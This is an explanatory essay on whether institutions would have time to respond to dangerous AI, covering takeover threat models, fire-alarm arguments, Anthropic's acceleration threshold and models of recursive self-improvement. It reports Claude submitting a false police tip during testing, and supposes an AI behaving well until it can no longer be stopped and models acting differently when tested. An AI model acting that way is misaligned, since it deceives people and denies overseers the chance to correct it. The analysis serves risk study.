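# Would society have time to respond to dangerous AI, and could almost-AGI systems speed up safety research?

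## What would it mean to have enough time?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build it, and they already use their own AI systems to write code and do research for the next ones. Some researchers fear that an AI far beyond human ability could escape human control, because nobody has a reliable way to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, which is called alignment. People may have some warning before such a system arrives. They would then need to act before it was too late, and AI systems just short of AGI might help by doing part of the remaining alignment research.

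In November 2026 some well-placed people thought very little time might be left. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if developers did not slow down. In the same interview, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough for anyone to notice things going wrong and respond. Other researchers expect a longer wait. In a debate Patel also published (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that leaves every human expert behind before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

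Neither forecast establishes how much time a government or company would have to respond once it was convinced of the danger. That interval has to be estimated separately, and it needs a clear start and end.

### Recognition and the point of no return

The available time starts at recognition, when people able to act believe in the danger strongly enough to act on it. For example, it starts when a chief executive or head of government becomes convinced, even if a researcher has already been worried for ten years. Institutions may reach this point at different times, so a company that recognises the danger a year before the legislature does has an extra year to work with.

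The end is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The response window is the clock time between the start and the end, measured in days, months and years rather than in the amount of progress made.

People who ask how much time is left often have in mind a date other than the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change course. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes that point from the day an AI reaches some level of ability, the day AI takes over AI research, the day AIs are visibly in charge, and the day everyone is dead. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point. That seems reasonable, though it means the end date in any estimate of the time left is only approximate.

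Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has argued that the point of no return could come years before a visible takeover. He reasons that people want a date so they know how long their efforts can still pay off, which is only as long as those efforts can change the course of events. An AI could end that period without controlling an army or a government. In one of his examples, a superhuman AGI is still confined to its developer's computers and has harmed nobody, but no one knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build their own versions, and there is not enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release unaligned systems that only another unaligned AGI could oppose. Kokotajlo places the point of no return while the first AGI is still confined, even though the conquest itself might take years.

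The example depends heavily on the premise that nobody can persuade the other groups in time. If a treaty or a shared halt were achievable within weeks, the same boxed AGI would be an emergency that people could still resolve. So the last useful moment to act depends on how fast people can respond as well as on the AI's abilities.

### The stopping-distance test

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car. A car travels some distance while the driver reacts and a further distance while it brakes, and perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. Institutions have a similar reaction time, in which they settle on a response. Their braking time has two parts, because they must first put a measure in place and then wait for it to take effect. Time suffices only if

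response window > time to decide + time to act + time for the action to work.

Suppose a government has 12 months to respond to dangerous AI. It needs 4 months to agree on a response, 5 months to pass a law and hire inspectors, and another 6 before the inspections hold dangerous projects back. That adds up to 15 months, so the response arrives 3 months late. If the government had drafted the law and trained the inspectors beforehand, the second step might take only 1 month. The response would then take 11 months, leaving a month to spare.

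The sum is correct only if the point of no return is the date by which a measure must already be working. In his example, Kokotajlo instead uses the last date when it would still have been worthwhile to start persuading people. Using his date in the sum would count the months of persuasion twice. In the terms of the test, the window in his example is still open because the other groups have released nothing yet, but less time remains than the response would take.

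In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) made much the same comparison for November 2026. Jurkovic thought superintelligence might come by about early 2028 if nobody intervened. If the leading company failed to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe would in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. (Pacing means deliberately slowing the research that makes AI more capable, up to and including a pause.) Yet most non-technical people in AI safety, in Jurkovic's opinion, were pursuing plans unlikely to produce results that soon. Someone with Erdil's expectations would reject the deadline, but for anyone who accepts it, a plan that takes three years would finish too late, even if it is otherwise sound.

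AI Impacts also lists objections to its own argument. For example, it is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, or whether deliberate steering has done much to keep civilisation alive. The objection that matters most here is that AI will probably speed up how fast we detect and respond to risks, as well as the risks themselves, so the quantities on the right-hand side of the test could shrink.

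Whether they shrink enough depends on the kind of response. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Capability research is the part that makes models more capable. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment, testing, and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). A field's research speed-up is how many times faster it advances with AI help than without it.

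Suppose that, in the invented case, AI makes capability research four times as fast, so the progress expected over 12 months takes only 3. The government still needs 15 months to respond, or 11 with preparation, so it would be far too late. Safety research that also sped up fourfold would still get 12 months' worth of work done before the point of no return, or 6 months' worth if it sped up only twofold. Institutions need a certain amount of calendar time, while safety research done by AI depends mainly on how fast it moves relative to capability research.

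### Almost-AGI systems and the milestones after them

An almost-AGI system does much of a researcher's work but falls short of AGI. Neither term has a precise definition, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an expert survey on AI timelines. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later date covers economic deployment as well as ability.

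The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones, and frames the first two as choices a company would make:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is the wording of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
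- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This definition and the one for SAR come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) distinguishes a SAR from an AC mainly by research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AC carries out experiments quickly but may still need people to decide which ones are worth running. The almost-AGI systems that might speed up safety research fall roughly between the two, when AI does much of the work but people still contribute and can check some of it. A company with a SAR has a strong incentive to make a handoff, which means letting AI systems run research or make decisions without people checking the substance.

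Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI systems drive this process by improving AI, and years of progress happen in months or less, it is an intelligence explosion.

### Where the dispute over speed comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage, including Good's proviso that the first such machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies such takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence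 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, and the speed affects which responses are feasible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that a fast takeoff may be impossible, but would leave very little time to solve the problem of control if people had not already solved it.

Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, building partly on older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that a somewhat worse AGI would be easier to build and have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest ones exist. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have built nothing comparable to what we have. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for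 scientific ability, whereas developers work hard to make every model useful. He also made his view measurable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. (At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years.) He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

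The dispute matters for reaction time because weaker systems give warning. If they transform the world first, people see the economic changes and probably some warning shots, which are harmful or alarming incidents, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action. People can then recognise the danger early, and institutions will already have practice with lesser problems. In Bostrom's fast case, people might not recognise the danger until after the point of no return, or might never recognise it.

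But gradual progress can still be fast. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a fast takeoff as a very rapid rise from one level of ability to a much riskier one, and notes that it can be continuous with earlier trends. Every intermediate system might appear in order, each a few weeks after the last. AI Impacts quotes his worry that if little calendar time separates the first significant warning shots from highly capable AI agents, researchers and decision-makers would have less time to take in the evidence.

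Kokotajlo also objects to using economic growth as the yardstick. Growth and the point of no return both result from AI's abilities, but they may depend on different abilities and follow after different delays, so the point of no return could come first. His historical parallel is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not clearly speed up until around 1850. He warns against relying on such analogies, and this one is loose, but his point about delays does not depend on it. A slow takeoff can also cut short the time to respond for political reasons. In another of his scenarios, weak AI systems earn so much money that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome.

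It is now hard to place Christiano on the gradual side as people understood it in 2018. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, with world output nowhere near doubling in four years, institutions would get little of the long economic warning his argument seemed to imply.

### A late arrival can leave a short window

Forecasters use "timelines" to mean estimates of when AGI or some other milestone will arrive. The response window is a different quantity, and either can change without the other. For example, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Eli Lifland's median date for an AC was mid-2032, more than six years away. But he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the AC in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three.

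The forecast arrival dates have since moved a lot. By August 2026, Lifland's median for an AC was January 2030, while Kokotajlo's was November 2027. In November, after new estimates of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR, the later milestone, would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028.

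A later date still helps because it leaves more years to draft laws, train inspectors and do safety research before anyone is in a hurry. Those years count toward the window only if people recognize the danger early. A government convinced in 2027 of a danger due in 2032 has about five years, even if the takeoff itself lasts only months. If it isn't convinced until the AC arrives, Lifland's 2025 figures give a 30% chance that it will face superintelligence within a year.

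## Would people recognise the danger early enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first alignment groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that nobody would get a clear signal that AGI was close before it arrived. Many people who think dangerous AI is still some way off expect to act once it is clearly close. If Yudkowsky was right, they may recognise the danger too late to respond.

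### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. He thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. People can then leave without embarrassment, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

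Yudkowsky doubts that any AI development could serve the same purpose, partly because experts often misjudge a breakthrough even when it is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project have even less information for judging when a breakthrough will come, because its date depends on what the best-informed people know.

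Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, which is a poor guide when tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked how many years back one would have to go before a single graduate student with current tools could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks by then. The most common answer was five years. Frontier work will still feel hard the year before AGI, because companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still hard.

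He suspects that most confident claims about timing are not based on any model of progress. At a conference where eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and said 44 years. The question format may explain part of the gap, because the first group had just answered questions about several particular jobs.

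Finally, people can explain away any single achievement, so although there may be many warning signs, people will always be able to argue about them. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky adds that an institution that handles a danger badly when it is thirty years away will probably still handle it badly when it is five years away.

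### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) answered him in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that alarms solve this or that people need one to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited, some of them increasingly nervous, but readily left when a person in a vest told them to.

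According to Grace, groups usually escape danger because concern builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern keeps growing, though more slowly than it should. In 1976, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the ozone-depletion hypothesis, and national bans on CFCs followed. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few worried people and led to the Asilomar conference, though some scientists were opposed until the end. Grace knows of no moment in either case when everyone was suddenly free to act.

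She also points out that people build fire alarms, deciding beforehand how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do. A person who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, so embarrassment has little influence on the rule. A government or company could write such rules for AI.

The disagreement matters most if takeoff is fast. Gradual escalation may be enough when a danger grows over decades, but if AI goes from worrying to unstoppable in a year, a society that responds slowly could do as badly as one that doesn't respond at all. Grace concedes that gradual escalation "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

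### How the two views have held up

Yudkowsky guessed that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts disagree as much as he expected. Christiano's and Erdil's forecasts, for example, are far apart. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, art and driving among the feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has achieved these, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

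But opinion has moved further than he thought likely. In the scenario he sketched, it might become acceptable very near the end to say that AGI was 10 or 15 years away. In 2026, prominent researchers openly discuss AGI arriving in one or two years. He also expected any general panic to be about relatively trivial dangers. Yet 73% of respondents in a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). This looks more like the gradual escalation Grace describes than like people sitting still in a smoke-filled room.

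### Companies, forecasters, governments and the public

These groups have not recognised the danger at the same time. AI companies see their own unreleased models and internal measurements, so they have the earliest evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic's research arm warned that AI was starting to speed up AI development and that people could eventually lose control of it. The research arm wanted the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing AI development, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

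Forecasters outside the AI companies have mostly underestimated progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but even he predicted that AI would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, so their better score may be partly luck. They may also see further ahead because they are closest to the leading projects.

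Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was basically right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. The forecasters therefore had less warning of an ability that could do direct harm. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on several catastrophic risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so it is not obvious which group a government should have listened to.

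Public concern was already high before the strongest evidence came out. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Four weeks later, outside evaluators published evidence that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The public seems to have become generally worried without that evidence, while many forecasters revised their predicted dates only after seeing it.

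Recognition by governments is harder to date. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the White House had set deadlines for six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These commitments are voluntary, and officials can support auditing without believing that a catastrophe may be a year or two away.

### A threshold that works like an alarm

Anthropic has built something close to the alarm Grace describes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when it sees that its models' capabilities are improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Automation of that research must also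 be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The company was less certain in a private version, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier AI models, had access to the private version. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

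METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

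So even a numerical threshold left room for argument, because the uncertainty in the measurement was larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic also wrote the rule, took the measurement and chose the public wording. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), it had revised the threshold since its previous assessment, as a company is free to do with its own rules. Outsiders could check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

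Outside review did help. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

But review takes time, and nearly four months passed between July 15 and the publication of METR's doubts. At double speed, that is more than seven months of progress at the old pace. The news then spread within hours, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the measurement the same day. The delay probably did little damage because the risk was still low. If Jurkovic is right that a pause may have to come within 6 to 12 months, another delay like it would take up about 30% to 60% of that time.

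### Warning shots

A warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, could convince people faster than a disputed measurement because an incident is easier to picture. It shows that something can go wrong, whereas a fire alarm would show that AGI is near.

An incident in July 2026 shows how easily people can miss a warning. Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the tip was marked as spam. This was one of the unintended actions Claude took on real websites during Anthropic's testing and internal use. Anthropic disclosed these actions in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and called their impact minimal. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI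 submits a false tip* (October 2026).

Anyone who mistook the tip for ordinary spam made an understandable error, since nothing shows that they knew an AI had sent it. An incident is a warning only to people who know what caused it, and here even the developer took two months to find out. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a similar case, an eleven-month gap in one of the company's automated safety filters that nobody had noticed.

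There may be no warning shot. An AI trying to avoid being stopped would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, and a developer might keep an early incident secret. Yudkowsky thinks there is a substantial chance that outsiders will see little before the equivalent of Hiroshima.

People can also get used to warnings. If each incident does little harm and the developer fixes the immediate fault, the next one will look routine. The Philadelphia case could encourage this, because Anthropic had grounds to call the impact minimal. Yet the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a broader step than fixing one fault. So small incidents can change what one company does, though it is much less clear that they can influence a government or a whole industry.

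The incidents that attract the most attention may not be the most informative. Cotra considers METR's acceleration finding the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and much bigger than the 2026 Hugging Face attack, which is named after a company that hosts AI models. An attack makes a clearer story than a steeper trend supported by mostly secret evidence. A public that relies on dramatic incidents could therefore become alarmed at the wrong time.

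### What people could measure instead

With regular measurement, recognising the danger early would depend less on luck. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it.

| Indicator | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on AI research tasks | How much of the work AI could do, and whether it is improving faster at safety or capability tasks |
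| AI alone compared with people, and with people using AI | Whether people still improve the results |
| Tests with an AI instructed to sabotage research | How often the company's checks catch it |
| Misalignment tests | How closely people need to watch the AI |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | How fast AI is progressing |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams |
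| Surveys on AI's role in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI to set research priorities or approve releases |
| Records of how researchers spend their time | How much time goes into checking AI's work |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of checking | How many errors get past reviewers |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether sabotage or concealment is becoming more common |
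| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people, and who is left to oversee it |
| How a company divides up its computing | Whether more of it goes to running AI internally |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether the company is replacing labour with machines |
| Lists of actions AI may take without approval | How much AI does unsupervised |

The indicators are most useful in combination. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, the company has a problem that neither figure would show alone. The comparisons between safety and capability research matter most for judging whether society has time to respond, because they would show which was falling behind.

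Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but AI systems are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Relying partly on other evidence, it still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Misalignment tests have another weakness, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

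Tests can become too easy to measure further progress. Records of spending, time and permissions avoid this problem, but they show what a company already lets AI do, so they may give less advance warning than a good test would. They are also commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with companies' figures combined into totals for the whole industry. Officials might then recognise the danger early, but voters and other companies still couldn't see the evidence.

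### Concern and readiness to act

The response window starts only when people believe in the danger strongly enough to act, and the polls do not show belief that strong. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and still oppose a pause that would eliminate jobs. The polls can, however, weaken the embarrassment that Yudkowsky describes, because a worried person can now see that most others are worried too.

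People would still have to agree on what to do. Yudkowsky suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act should imagine that everyone else shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on the right policy. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not the obstacle. Grace's closest historical candidate for a worldwide alarm is the bombing of Hiroshima, and even then it was unclear how people should respond. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

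Anthropic's conduct suggests that a company can believe in a danger and still carry on because it expects its rivals to. Anthropic warned about loss of control in June, and its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, yet its models kept improving at about twice the earlier pace through October. More evidence of the danger would not by itself change such a company's decision, but a rule that bound every company might.

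## How long could the window last in theory?

A rule that bound every company would take time to agree on and enforce. The time available depends partly on how fast AI improves once AI systems do most of the research. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this, and in the simplest model a single number, r, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### The feedback loop

Developers improve AI by using more computing power (compute) or by improving the software. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods, data and the tools that let a model act. Better software gets more useful thinking out of the same chips. If AI systems do the research, they can use some of that extra thinking to improve the software again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's models cannot yet design their own successors unaided.

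But research gets harder over time because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the loop may not accelerate progress. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish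 in a month and a half, and later doublings can come faster still. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

The first AI able to do all this research might be slow at first. Eth and Davidson expect that the chips used to train it could run millions of copies. But if each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Later efficiency gains would shorten that time.

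### How r sets the pace

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Quality doubles when the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking, either because each copy of the AI needs less compute to run or because each copy is more capable.

On this definition, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI supplies all the effort and the number of chips stays fixed, twice as much effort is also available each month. So each doubling takes

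2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this is less than 1 and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. (Eth and Davidson estimated about 6 months for software progress in early 2025, when people still did most of the research.) Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. At r = 1.5, they take 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2 and 1.6 months, or about 13 months in total. At r = 1, each takes 4 months, or 20 in total. At r = 0.8, they take 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7 and 8 months, or about 29 in total.

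| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings, if the first takes 4 months | Five doublings, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 124 months | 31 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 7.3 months |
| 1 | the same | 20 months | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 11 months | 2.8 months |
| 4 | 0.59 times | 9 months | 2.3 months |

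Eth and Davidson think full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two, so the last column matters. Over five doublings, starting with a doubling time of 1 month instead of 4 saves more time than raising r from 1 to 4. Even at r = 0.8, where progress slows, software that starts with a 1-month doubling time becomes 32 times as good in just over seven months.

The formula can't hold forever, because at r = 1.5 and with a first doubling that takes 4 months, it gives infinitely many doublings within about 19 months. In reality, r must fall as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far beyond human ability those limits are.

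These figures measure the length of a takeoff, and the response window may be longer or shorter. Suppose r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 4 months, and the point of no return comes after five doublings. A government that recognises the danger at the start has 13 months to respond, but one that waits until three doublings have passed has less than four.

Waiting for visible acceleration would be a mistake for the same reason. In this example, the first two doublings take 4 months and 3.2 months, so nobody could compare them until seven months had passed, and the difference would be hard to measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model with a similar threshold, and finds that AI development can cross it before acceleration becomes visible. Progress can also be rapid without crossing the threshold, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly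 doubled in speed doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

### Published estimates of r

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing past software gains with the growth in human effort. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), and 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

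Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of r to about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and some gains that multiply together. They lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers had more compute to experiment with every year. Under that range, five doublings would take from 11 months to more than ten years if the first takes 4 months, or from about three months to two and a half years if the first takes 1 month. The adjustments are rough judgements, and the final range leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

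In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the loop as it works now, when AI does only part of the research. They put r at about 1, because algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs also grew about threefold. They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to examine how much more research gets done as models improve.

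Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress slows unless those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity gain.

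At 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2. If the numbers of people and chips stayed the same, each doubling would then take about 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took 4 months, five would take about 40 months. They would take 20 months if AI took over the rest of the research and r stayed at 1. So this result is compatible with Eth and Davidson's, which assumes that AI already does all of the research.

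I would not take much comfort from the 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, r would be about 2 and the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, below 9%. They also expect each point to add more to research as models improve. In a METR (2026) note about the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

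### Would compute run short?

The main objection to a software-driven takeoff is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

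Economists can express this with a formula in which the speed of progress depends on compute (C) and thinking work (L), both relative to today's levels:

speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily compute and thinking work can replace each other. If ρ is negative and compute stays at today's level, even unlimited thinking work can only raise the speed to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. At ρ = −0.4, a value based on US manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6. At −0.2 it is 32, and at 0 there is no ceiling. Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue that a software-only takeoff could stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

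Yet even a ceiling of 6 could leave a short window. Suppose software quality doubles every six months today, AI reaches the ceiling at once, and r is 1.5. Progress would at first be six times as fast, so the first doubling would take a month. Each later doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last, so the first five would take about 15 months in total and the sixth another ten. The ceiling would prevent runaway progress, but institutions still wouldn't have several years to respond.

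Another way to account for fixed compute is to lower r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and they assume that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. If so, doubling only the thinking work gives about a third of the benefit of doubling every input. An r of 3 becomes 1, and the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 falls below 0.5.

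Davidson replies to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. The number of experiments grows with the amount of thinking work, so r would not have to fall as far. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer of these than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but total compute and the number of researchers were also growing, so it doesn't show what would happen if the chips stayed fixed.

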